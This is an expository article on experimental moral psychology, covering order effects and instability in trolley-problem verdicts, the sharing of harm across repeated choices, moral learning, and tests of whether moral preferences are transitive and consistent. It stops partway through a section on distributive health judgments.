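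Each case in the series differs only slightly from the one before, so anyone who thinks that none of these differences matters has to give the same verdict on the first and last cases. Most people who began by forbidding the push accepted this conclusion, but most who began by permitting the switch did not.

### Professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order effects were about the same size among professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Besides trolley cases, they used pairs about luck, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and another who happens to hit nobody. Other pairs contrasted doing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer your own. When a case like Footbridge came first, 73 per cent of the philosophers gave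 it and the Switch-type case the same rating, compared with 54 per cent when the Switch-type case came first.

Later in the questionnaire, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, defined as the claim that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had seen the Switch-type case first, 62 per cent accepted it, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen it second. They seemed to choose a principle to fit verdicts that the order had influenced. Philosophers also shifted on a principle about luck but not on one about doing and allowing, while the other participants showed the opposite pattern on those two principles.

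Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question, and were told to think of arguments on both sides and of how they would respond to different versions of the case. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, twice as long as the others. Every participant judged the Switch case and either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of a runaway boxcar, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

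| Case | Average when first | Average when second | Size of the difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The order moved the average verdict on Switch from slightly good to slightly bad. It also affected how many people gave Push and Switch the same rating: 24 per cent did when Switch came first, and 45 per cent when Push came first.

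The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. People who had to reflect drew more distinctions between the cases, but the order influenced them just as much. Among the philosophers, 20 per cent claimed expertise on the trolley problem and double effect, and 40 per cent said that they had held a stable opinion beforehand, but the effect was no smaller in either group. When Switch came second, the share giving both cases the same rating rose from 26 to 56 per cent among professors who specialised in ethics, and from 42 to 52 per cent among the other philosophers. The effect was larger among the specialists, but this comparison included only 99 of them and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. These results surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who still doubt that the order would sway Thomson herself.

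The shift in principles did not recur. This time 59 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62 per cent after seeing it second. The new questionnaire put questions about a disease and a nuclear accident between the trolley cases and the principles, which may have weakened any influence of the order. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the earlier 16-point difference was real.

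### The same questions a week later

Things other than order might also make a verdict unstable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six cases in which one person's death would save five, and asked them again six to eight days later. Each person saw the cases in the same order both times, so a change of order can't explain a change of verdict.

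On average, 49 per cent of participants changed their rating of a given case, and 14 per cent moved from one side of the scale to the other, for instance from "should do it" to "should not". Ten per cent reversed their verdict in this way on the Footbridge case, and 20 per cent did so on a case called Gas, the highest rate of the six cases. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts. The six cases did not include Switch, the case whose verdicts change most in the experiments on order.

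In a third round with 241 of the participants, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs that people had changed their ratings for good reasons. Such changes should have lasted, but the odds of a further change were about three times as high for ratings that had already changed once as for those that had not. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their ratings. About 16 per cent of participants said that thinking or talking about the cases had changed their mind about at least one, but these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

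Some of this instability may come from carelessness in answering a survey, which would not carry over to decisions that people take seriously. Even so, Robin Hanson argues that mistakes could produce cycles, and the figures give a rough estimate of how common such mistakes are. If someone chooses wrongly between two options with probability *e*, independently each time, the chance that she gives different answers on two occasions is 2*e*(1 − *e*). If that chance is 14 per cent, the chance that she ranks three options in a circle by mistake, which is *e*(1 − *e*), is 7 per cent.

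### Why one verdict moves and the other stays

A wish to treat like cases alike may explain why people who refuse to kill one person to save five refuse again in the next case, but it doesn't explain why most people who agree to turn the trolley still don't agree to the push. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people look for a justification when they forbid something but not when they permit it. Someone who forbids the push may think of a principle such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which also rules out turning the trolley. But someone who permits turning the trolley may have no principle in mind to apply to the next case.

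An emotional explanation is that most people feel an aversion to pushing a man to his death, and if this feeling lingers, it will make turning the trolley seem worse too, whereas the Switch case arouses little feeling that could affect a later verdict. The 2015 study provides some evidence against this. In its Drop case, a person is dropped through a trapdoor without physical contact, and participants condemned this less than pushing. Yet when Drop came before Switch, the share who rated the two cases the same rose by 24 points, from 46 to 70 per cent, slightly more than the 21-point rise for Push.

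Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, propose that people carry over a way of seeing the causal structure of a case. In the Switch case, the rescue and the death lie on separate paths from the act, whereas in the Footbridge case they form a single chain, because the man dies as a means. The asymmetry then arises as follows:

1. Someone who judges Footbridge first thinks of the act as killing. In the Switch case she can also trace a path from the act to a death, so she attends to that path and judges the act more harshly than she otherwise would.
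2. Someone who judges Switch first thinks of the act as saving. In the Footbridge case she can't trace a path from the act to the rescue that avoids the man's death, so her verdict stays where it was.

To compare the causal theory with the emotional one, Wiegmann and Waldmann invented a case in which the agent pushes three people off the track to safety. The train then continues and kills someone further along, whom their bodies would have protected. Every causal path to the death therefore includes the rescue. For this reason, the causal theory predicts no order effect between this case and the ordinary push, whereas the emotional theory predicts that aversion left over from the ordinary push will make the rescue seem worse when it is judged second. Wiegmann and Waldmann found no order effect, as the causal theory predicted.

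Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, removed most of the emotion by replacing the people with teacups. In one case, a toy train will break five cups unless someone diverts it towards one. In the other, the only way to stop a toy truck from breaking the cups is to throw one of them at it. They asked 311 people whether one cup should be broken to save five. Participants were less willing to divert the train after judging the throw, which is hard to explain by lingering horror. But they were also more willing to throw a cup after judging the train, which the causal theory doesn't predict, because breaking the thrown cup is a means of saving the others. When 333 other people judged whether the acts violated a household rule against breaking cups, the order made no difference.

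The 2015 study poses a similar problem for the causal theory. Participants thought Drop less bad after they had judged Switch, even though the victim in Drop is used as a means, as in Push. They also judged Drop less harshly than Push, and their verdicts on Drop changed more with the order of the cases. This suggests that the effect of order depends on how firmly people hold a verdict as well as on the causal structure of the case.

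Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell's theory of "deontological coherence" (2016) allows for both. They describe moral reasoning as an attempt to fit verdicts, principles and other beliefs into a coherent whole, in which verdicts and principles can change each other. A firm verdict would then shift a weaker one towards it when cases are judged in sequence. When neither verdict is firm, as with the teacups, both can move. People should also adjust their principles, as the philosophers did in 2012 but not in 2015. One result from 2015 does fit the theory, since participants without philosophy degrees accepted the doctrine of double effect more often after judging Push than after judging Drop, by 60 to 50 per cent. The doctrine treats Push and Drop alike, but people who saw a sharper contrast with Switch may have been more inclined to accept a principle that justified the contrast.

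*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,023 people, nearly all without legal training, decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases. In the first study, 199 people imagined being a judge who must decide whether a patient may end his life on hospital premises so that his organs can save two others. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version and depression in the other. Across the studies, the verdict on one case in a pair stayed stable while the verdict on the other depended on the order, as with trolley cases. But in some pairs the changeable verdict moved away from the verdict on the earlier case, which is the opposite of what should happen if people were trying to be consistent. The earlier case may have drawn attention to something that people would otherwise have overlooked, which could push a verdict in either direction. However, attempts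 to draw attention to the same information in other ways did not produce the effect.

### Whether unstable verdicts can support a moral theory

Philosophers use verdicts on cases as evidence for principles, and unstable verdicts are poor evidence. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong explain that if someone gives incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances, at least one of them is wrong. She can't tell which to trust unless something about one of the occasions is known to distort judgment. Her conflicting verdicts raise the same kind of problem as a disagreement between two equally competent people.

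This argument counts against some theories more than others. The verdict against pushing changes little with the order of the cases, so a theory may still rely on it. The verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley, which Thomson eventually gave up, is unstable. A principle meant to explain why turning is permissible and pushing is not depends on both verdicts.

Philosophers who trust their own verdicts have replied that training improves those verdicts, a reply known as the expertise defence. Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that the experiments on order effects do not refute it. A philosopher who already has a view on the trolley cases can report it from memory, while other people must work out an answer on the spot, so the two groups are doing different tasks. Rini's example is Peter Singer, who has argued for decades that we should help the distant poor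 just as we should save a child drowning in front of us. If someone asked him about those two cases, he would remember his answer, and the order of the questions wouldn't change it. The philosophers who showed order effects may therefore be those who had never settled on a verdict, or who knew that their verdicts fluctuated. That would do little harm to moral theory if such people don't base theories on these verdicts. Rini also points out that John Rawls told philosophers in 1951 to rely only on confident and stable judgments, so a philosopher's skill might lie in discarding bad intuitions rather than in having better ones.

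Schwitzgebel replies that the 2015 study asked philosophers whether their opinions were stable, and that those who said yes were no less affected by the order of the cases. If they can't tell which of their verdicts are stable, they can't follow Rawls's advice. Rini doubts that the question was a good test, since few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable. A better test would recruit philosophers who use these verdicts in their own work and consider them reliable.

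Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object that the argument proves too much. The order of information also affects perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning, and nobody concludes that we should distrust them all. Sometimes the order is part of the evidence, since a smile followed by a frown means something different from the reverse. Schwitzgebel agrees that an order effect alone is no reason to reject a source of evidence, but holds that the size and frequency of the effects matter. He and Cushman found them in every type of case they tried. He accepts that most philosophers may be unaffected by any one change of order, but even a modest chance of instability in each verdict becomes a larger risk when an argument relies on several. If each of three verdicts independently has a 20 per cent chance of being unstable,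 the chance that all three are stable is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent.

Horne and Livengood also distinguish order effects proper from what they call updating effects. Most experiments record each verdict before showing the next case, so people who see Footbridge first may learn something from it and apply it to Switch, which would not be irrational. Thomson, for example, changed her own verdict on Switch after thinking about a version with a third option. Schwitzgebel thinks it unlikely that specialists learned anything new from cases they already knew, and the 2015 study partly supports him, since familiarity made no difference.

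To distinguish learning from mere influence, an experimenter could have everyone judge both cases and then ask for both verdicts again. If people had learned something from the Footbridge case, those who saw it second would revise their verdict on Switch, and the two groups would then agree. The questions about general principles come closest to this test, because participants answered them only after judging both cases. The philosophers' answers to these questions depended on the order in 2012 but not in 2015.

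## Choices that put the same people at risk repeatedly

When the same people are in danger in two cases, the first choice can be a good reason to choose differently in the second, because a person who has already suffered for the others can object to suffering for them again.

*Sequential decision-making impacts moral judgment* (Bostyn and Roets, 2022) reports five preregistered studies with 1,890 participants in total. Most researchers give participants unrelated dilemmas, but Bostyn and Roets repeated dilemmas with the same possible victims. They found that deciding in sequence changed which judgments people favoured. Besides wanting to avoid harming anyone and to keep the total harm low, many participants wanted to spread the harm across everyone who might suffer it.

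In the fourth study, a group would receive six electric shocks unless the participant diverted some of them to one individual. Bostyn and Roets asked some participants how many shocks they would divert, and 32 per cent chose exactly one, which would leave the individual with one shock and the group with five.

### Six rounds of shocks

Suppose the group has five members, and each shock hits either all five or the one person. If a bystander diverts *k* of the six shocks, the one person receives *k*, each of the five receives 6 − *k*, and the total is *k* + 5(6 − *k*), or 30 − 4*k*.

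| Shocks diverted | Shocks to the one person | Shocks to each of the five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| One | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| Three (taking turns) | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Five | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| All six | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Someone who wants as few shocks as possible diverts all six shocks, someone who refuses to harm anyone diverts none, and someone who wants equal shares diverts three. Diverting only one is harder to explain. It leaves a difference of four shocks between the one person and each of the others, but so does diverting five, which prevents 16 more shocks. Anyone who cared only about the total number of shocks and how evenly they were shared would choose five over one. The participants who chose one were probably also reluctant to cause harm themselves.

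Bostyn and Roets argue that such answers don't fit "competition models" of moral judgment, in which people's wish to avoid harming others conflicts with their wish to minimise harm, and the stronger wish alone determines their choice. They suggest that each person balances several concerns in their own way, but add that the finding needs corroboration. Asking how many of six shocks to divert may have encouraged people to pick a number between none and all six.

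A bystander can still strike this kind of balance using one fixed scale. Suppose she gives each option a penalty of 1 for every shock anyone receives and 20 for every shock she diverts, plus the square of the difference between the number of shocks the one person receives and the number each of the five receives. Squaring makes large differences count heavily. Diverting no shocks gives a total penalty of 30 + 0 + 36 = 66, diverting one gives 26 + 20 + 16 = 62, and diverting two gives 66 again. Diverting three or more is worse. These weights are invented, but a bystander who used them would divert one shock and be as consistent as someone who diverted all six.

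A consequentialist might also have a reason to spread the shocks if each one hurt more than the last. Suppose the harm to a person is the square of the number of shocks she receives. Diverting all six then does 36 units of harm, while diverting five does 30, with 25 to the one person and 1 to each of the five others. Diverting three, so that everyone receives three, does 54 units, and diverting one does 126. On this assumption, a consequentialist would divert five rather than take equal turns or divert only one.

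### One rule for the whole series

A bystander who takes turns diverts the first shock, lets the second hit the five, diverts the third, and so on. Her options are the same in every round, so a rule that considers only the present round must recommend the same option each time unless it treats the options as tied. Judged round by round, she seems to care about how many people are shocked in odd rounds and about not harming anyone herself in even ones.

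But she could be following a single rule throughout, which is to give the next shock to whoever has had fewer so far and, if everyone has had the same number, to choose the option with fewer shocks. In the first round nobody has had a shock, so she diverts it to the one person. In the second, that person has had one and the five have had none, so she lets it hit the five. Everyone has then had one shock, and the pattern repeats until each person has had three. Her rule always puts equal shares above a lower total, so it matters morally that the rounds differ in who has already suffered.

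Replacing the one person with a newcomer after the first round would test whether she is following this rule. Nobody present would then have had more shocks than anyone else, so the rule would require her to divert again. If she had alternated only to make up for having harmed somebody, she might refuse to divert even though the newcomer had received no shocks. Psychologists call such switching between good and bad behaviour moral balancing. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* that, in experiments, a first moral or immoral act sometimes leads to balancing and sometimes to more of the same behaviour.

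The case for taking turns also depends on the same person always being the alternative victim, because only then do equal shares and the lowest total conflict. If the six people changed places so that each sat alone for one round, the bystander could divert every shock and each person would receive exactly one. Workers who took turns on the side track could likewise have both equal shares and the lowest total.

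In that situation, taking turns equalizes the shocks but raises the total from 6 to 18, because the five receive 15 between them so that one person can avoid three. Many people will think equality doesn't justify the extra shocks. The one person can reply that none of the five ends up with more shocks than she does.

The active-harm rule raises a different objection. A bystander who diverted the first shock can even things out by doing nothing in the second round, which the rule allows, but one who did nothing in the first round can do so only by shocking someone who was safe. Judging the series as one plan might help Mary with the two dials, but it doesn't help this bystander, because taking turns leaves the one person worse off than if the bystander had never intervened.

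### Fairness between rounds

Philosophers have mostly discussed fairness between one person and five as a problem about a single choice. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek considered a version of Foot's scarce drug case, in which the drug could save either one person or five others. He said he would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an equal chance. John Broome argued in "Fairness" (1990) that people's claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. If people have equal claims to something they can't share, a lottery at least gives them equal chances of getting it. Broome accepted that other considerations can outweigh fairness. Both were writing about whom to help, so it would take a further argument to show that a bystander may use a coin toss to decide whether to harm someone.

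If the bystander tossed a coin before each of the six shocks, everyone would receive three on average. But the chance of exactly three each is only 20 in 64, or 31 per cent, and there is a 22 per cent chance that one side would receive at least five. Taking turns guarantees three each. She can share out the harm this way only over a series, because a single round lets her share out only the risk.

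People who value lotteries may disagree about whether losing one round gives someone a stronger claim in the next. If people are owed only a fair chance, the loser has no complaint, and the result should not affect the next toss. If a chance is only a substitute for the benefit, the loser has still gone without that benefit, which seems a reason to favour her next time. Broome's account suggests the second view, since he thought a lottery satisfied claims only partially. Anyone the trolley kills cannot take part in a later round, so the bystander can share out the risk of death but not the deaths themselves.

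Herman (2024), in *Duty and Deontology*, questions the idea that duty is "one and done", so that an agent who has chosen correctly has nothing more to do until the next choice. In her view, a duty expresses an underlying value, and the agent has to keep attending to that value as her own acts change the situation. For example, a good dentist keeps asking whether it hurts, even if the patient has consented to treatment. Someone who helps a person in need today may have no obligation to continue tomorrow, but she should say so and perhaps help find someone else who can.

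On this view, the bystander's responsibility to the person she shocked doesn't end with the first round. Herman thinks people should, where possible, have a say in what others do to them, so the bystander should ask all six how they want to divide the shocks. They might agree to take turns, or the one person might offer to take them all, so Herman's argument doesn't lead directly to equal shares. Without such an agreement, her view would probably count against diverting any shocks, since she holds that lives and limbs are not available for calculations of advantage.

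### Real shocks

Answers about imaginary shocks may not predict what people would do with real ones. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told 192 students at Ghent University that five mice would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to redirect it to a single mouse. Only 16 per cent did not press the button, compared with 34 per cent of 83 students who read about the same choice and said they would not. No mouse was actually shocked. The students' general preferences on hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. Evans (2019) replied that there was not enough evidence to conclude that these preferences worked differently in real dilemmas, but accepted that people are more willing to sacrifice one for many when the consequences are real. Each student chose only once, so the experiment could not show whether they wanted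 to share out harm.

Later experiments at Ghent used human volunteers and gave each participant two choices. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes how three volunteers sat with electrodes on their wrists, and two of them would receive a painful shock. To redirect it to the third, the participant had to approach that volunteer, make eye contact and push a button attached to the volunteer's shoulder. The participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. The volunteers had agreed to take part, which weakens the objection to harming the third person, and the 2018 paper had given this effect of consent as a reason to use mice.

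*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that, in two such studies with 794 participants, about a third changed their decision in the second round, mainly to share the harm equally. An earlier version with 438 participants, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), put the figure at 35 per cent. In this experiment, redirecting both times would cause two shocks, both to the same person, while switching would cause only one more, with each of the three volunteers receiving one.

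Bostyn also reports that a participant's first decision did not predict the second. This is compatible with two thirds of participants repeating their decision. If 79 per cent chose a given option in each round, and the two decisions were independent, then 2 × 0.79 × 0.21, or 33 per cent, would switch. The rate of switching alone therefore doesn't show that people were trying to be fair.

The reasons participants gave are better evidence. One said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before". But not everyone was concerned with equal shares. Some thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, and others wanted to leave the matter to fate.

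People also change their choices within a story. In *Wait, did I do that?* (2022), Frechen and Brouwer gave 239 people scenarios that required two successive decisions about harming one person to spare several. About 29 per cent of second decisions differed from the first. In a further study, 63 people made only one decision. They were generally more willing to sacrifice one person than participants who had already made a decision in the same story.

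People seem to behave more uniformly when the effects of their choices can't add up. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, asked 301 people to make 15 trolley choices in which the trolley would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses. Only one randomly selected scenario would count, so nobody could lose repeatedly. In the six scenarios where the tracks held unequal numbers of bonuses, 83 per cent of participants with weaker "dark" personality traits, such as narcissism, always chose to destroy fewer bonuses, as did 90 per cent of those with stronger ones. The stakes were small sums of money rather than pain, which may also explain why so many participants always chose the smaller loss.

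### Learning from what happened last time

Earlier choices can also influence later ones by teaching people what to expect. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) gave 130 people the same dilemma 125 times. A runaway wagon carrying pathogens could go into a city's reservoir or onto a closed track where a colleague was working. An accident at the reservoir would give about 100 people a disease that kills around 2 per cent of those infected, while an accident on the closed track would kill the colleague. Choosing the reservoir followed the rules against killing and against ignoring the closure sign, but choosing the closed track put fewer lives at risk.

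Either track could turn out to be harmless, and the chance of this changed gradually during the experiment. In 30 per cent of rounds, a faulty computer sent the wagon to the track the participant had not chosen. These faults allowed researchers to distinguish two kinds of learning. In model-free learning, a person repeats whatever choice came before a good outcome, even if the computer sent the wagon the wrong way. In model-based learning, a person considers how the outcome came about, so a good outcome after a fault makes them less likely to repeat their choice.

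| Where the wagon went | Repeated the choice after a good outcome | Repeated the choice after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To the chosen track | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| To the other track | 88.6% | 88.7% |

Purely model-free learning would produce the same difference in both rows, and purely model-based learning would reverse it in the second. The results fall between the two. In the mathematical model that Tahmasebi and colleagues fitted to each participant's choices, model-based learning had an average weight of 45 per cent. The effects were small, since people repeated their choice almost nine times in ten whatever the outcome. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have learned to favour a particular track or key rather than a moral strategy.

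The colleague was back at work in every round, so nobody's suffering accumulated as it did for the people receiving shocks. But someone who always tried to minimise deaths might still have had a reason to switch tracks. An accident at the reservoir would kill about two people and an accident on the closed track one, so the reservoir was the better choice by that standard whenever an accident was more than twice as likely on the closed track. This was possible because the chance of an accident on each track could vary between 25 and 75 per cent, but past outcomes were the only evidence of it.

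Model-free learning uses that evidence badly. If a participant chooses the closed track but the computer sends the wagon to the reservoir and nobody is harmed, she learns something about the reservoir but not whether her colleague would have escaped.

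## Tests of whether people's moral choices fit a single ranking

People sometimes change their answer to a moral question because of what happened last time, but they also change it for no apparent reason. This makes it hard to tell from their choices whether they rank the options consistently. A woman with one fixed ranking who picks the option she ranks lower from a pair one time in five will choose among three options in a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) 16 per cent of the time. Over ten separate sets of three options, she has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.84¹⁰) of producing at least one circle, so a circle does not prove that her values are circular.

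Tversky therefore suggested defining preferences by probabilities. To measure these, researchers ask a person about the same pair of options many times and record how often the person picks each one.

### Three kinds of consistency

Regenwetter and colleagues used this approach in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, which they describe as the first mathematically correct test of whether moral preferences are transitive. They compared three models of how a person with transitive preferences might answer. Let P(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the person picks *x* when choosing between *x* and *y*.

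| Model | What the person has | What her choices must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking, which she follows at least half the time on every pair | If *x* ranks above *y*, then P(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0.5 |
| Limited error | One ranking, which she rarely departs from | If *x* ranks above *y*, then P(*x*, *y*) is at least some high figure, such as 0.9 |
| Random utility | Several transitive rankings, one of which governs each choice | P(*x*, *y*) is the total probability of the rankings that put *x* above *y* |

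The bystander whose three rules rank her options ABC, BCA and CAB shows how the first and third models differ. Suppose that each time she faces a choice, one of the rules comes to mind at random and she follows it. She will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. No single ranking fits these figures, so she violates the weak utility model. But she satisfies the random utility model, because she follows a transitive ranking every time.

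All 28 participants gave answers consistent with both the weak utility and random utility models. The limited-error model fit poorly, so people were not following one ranking with only occasional slips. A statistical comparison of the models favoured random utility, in which the person's preferences are uncertain. Robin Hanson predicted similar results in *Intransitivity Is Invisible*.

The weak utility model is easy to satisfy when there are few options. With three options, there are eight possible patterns of majority choices, and only two are circular, so random choice probabilities would fit the model three times in four. With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 patterns fit, or 12 per cent. The limited-error model is far stricter. With three options and a minimum of 0.9, random probabilities would satisfy it only 0.6 per cent of the time.

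Choice probabilities can also hide cycles. If a man ranked A above B, B above C and C above A on half of all occasions, and reversed all three verdicts on the other half, he would pick each option from each pair half the time. He would fit both of the successful models even though his answers went in a circle every time. For a similar reason, Birnbaum (2020) argues in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* that tests based on choice probabilities can lead to false conclusions about transitivity when people's preferences are mixed and their answers contain errors. The result for the 28 participants is therefore good evidence that they did not have one stable circular preference, but weaker evidence that they never judged in circles.

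### Trading civilians against soldiers

Most trolley cases offer only two options, so they can't show whether someone would accept a compromise. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave 1,745 American adults a dilemma that allowed compromises. Country A is certain to win a war that the rulers of country B started. If A uses only conventional weapons, six million soldiers will die. If A also bombs civilians, B will surrender sooner. Killing four million civilians would save almost all the soldiers, and killing fewer would save some of them. Participants chose the outcome that felt morally right.

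Participants judged 21 versions of this dilemma in random order. The number of soldiers saved for each civilian killed ranged from 1.17 to 7, so killing the most civilians always led to the fewest deaths overall. The heaviest bombing was therefore always the best option under the numbers rule, while no bombing was always the best under the active-harm rule. Everyone judged the 21 versions twice. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

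To test for consistency, Guzmán and colleagues used the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases fit one set of preferences as prices change. A person who chooses *x* reveals that she considers it at least as good as everything else on offer. If *y* is worse than something else on offer, she also reveals that she considers *x* better than *y*. Under the axiom, if her choices reveal *x* to be at least as good as *y*, directly or through a chain of other options, none of her choices may reveal *y* to be better than *x*.

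Two versions of the dilemma are enough for a violation. Suppose a participant makes these choices:

| | At risk | Her choice | Another available option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First war | 4 million civilians, 6 million soldiers | Spare no civilians, save 6 million soldiers | Spare 1 million civilians, save 4 million soldiers |
| Second war | 2 million civilians, 7 million soldiers | Spare 1 million civilians, save 3 million soldiers | Spare no civilians, save 7 million soldiers |

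In the first war, she spares no civilians and saves six million soldiers. In the second, she spares one million civilians and saves three million soldiers. These choices contradict each other. In the first war, she could have spared one million civilians and saved four million soldiers, which is better than her second choice. Because she rejected that option, she must rank her first choice above her second. But in the second war, she could have spared no civilians and saved seven million soldiers, which is better than her first choice, so she must also rank her second choice above her first. She sacrifices all the civilians when each death saves 1.5 soldiers, but only half of them when each death saves 3.5.

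Most real participants committed no violations, although the 21 versions allowed up to 152. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61. A second simulated group had a median of 45. Their answers depended on the number of soldiers saved per civilian, as real people's did on average, but were otherwise unrelated from one version to another.

| Framing | Compromised at least once | Gave the same extreme answer every time | No violations, all participants | No violations, those who compromised |
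|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians opposed the war, soldiers conscripted | 64% | 31% | 71% | 59% |
| Civilians supported the war | 57% | 38% | 77% | 64% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 47% | 46% | 78% | 58% |

The overall figures include many people who always spared every civilian or always saved every soldier, and who therefore could not violate the axiom. This makes the last column more informative. Even among people who compromised, about six in ten were perfectly consistent, and about nine in ten had at most seven violations.

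Their answers also fit the kind of fixed score that rules out cycles. If *c* and *s* are the numbers of surviving civilians and soldiers in millions, the average answers were close to those of someone who chooses the option with the highest value of

√(*wc*) + √((1 − *w*)*s*),

where *w* is the weight given to civilians. Because of the square roots, each additional survivor in a group counts for slightly less than the one before, which favours compromises. The weight was 0.61 when neither group had been willing to take part in the war. With that weight, the options in the first war score as follows:

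| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.03 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.53 |

The best option spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers.

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have an unconscious system that weighs moral values and finds the best available balance. They argue that conscious reasoning couldn't produce consistent compromises, because a participant would need to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. They also claim that no inflexible rule could produce such compromises.

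However, someone who always chose the option halfway between the two extremes would satisfy the axiom, apart from the effects of rounding, without weighing anything. If *C* civilians and *S* soldiers are at risk, the halfway option maximizes *c* × *s*, since this product equals *cS*(1 − *c*/*C*) and peaks when *c* is half of *C*. Most participants can't have followed this rule, because they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian killed saved more of them. But an individual's consistent compromises could come from this rule, so they don't prove that she weighed the values at stake.

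### Whether the rule against harm can be traded off

Guzmán and colleagues designed the war dilemma to test the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. According to this theory, the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge triggers an emotional reaction against doing it, while conscious reasoning about the number of lives at stake favors it. In a 2012 paper, Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested that the emotional reaction acts as an absolute demand, which people can't weigh against other values. They called this speculative and asked for a test.

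If they were right, nobody should choose to bomb some of the civilians, since doing so breaks the prohibition without saving the most lives. Yet 71 per cent of participants compromised in at least one of their two rounds. Of these, 85 per cent did so at least three times in a round, too often for the compromises to be slips. Random slips would also have led to many violations of the axiom. Guzmán and colleagues checked this by simulating people who always intended to choose an extreme but sometimes chose a compromise by accident. Among simulated people with six or seven compromises, only 27 per cent had seven or fewer violations in the first framing, compared with 90 per cent of real participants.

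In *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023), a comment on the study, Greene replied that his theory does not rule out compromises. He cited earlier work in which the theory allowed people to respond to the numbers at stake and to combine emotional aversion with an assessment of outcomes. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues objected that he had not addressed their main point, that the compromises were consistent with each other. They argued that the version of the theory that combines emotion and reasoning does not specify how many civilians a person will think it right to sacrifice, and includes no process for finding the best option. They concluded that no version of the theory could explain the results.

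This conclusion is too strong. If the aversion to killing contributed a fixed amount to a total score, and people chose the option with the highest score, the dual-process theory would predict consistent choices. It would still involve two processes but would be hard to distinguish from the theory of Guzmán and colleagues. Greene himself wrote in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that the dual-process theory gets much right but needs revision.

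The experiment refutes the claim that nobody can trade off the rule against harm, but it doesn't show that everybody can. When the soldiers had volunteered, 36 per cent of participants never sacrificed a civilian in any of the 21 versions, which is what someone following an absolute prohibition would do. Choosing a bombing policy on a screen may also set off a weaker alarm than pushing a man to his death. Guzmán and colleagues expected a strong alarm, because the civilians' deaths are a means to an end and because the bombing of cities in the Second World War caused moral outrage. But they did not test whether people would make similar compromises about pushing someone.

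### When options look similar

Moral choices are less consistent when the options look alike in one respect. In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018) asked people which of two groups of patients a health service should treat. They measured health on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), and treatment would restore everyone in the chosen group to perfect health.

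| Group | Health if untreated | Gain per patient | Patients | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 27 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.13 | 19 | 2.47 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15 | 2.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.22 | 12 | 2.64 |

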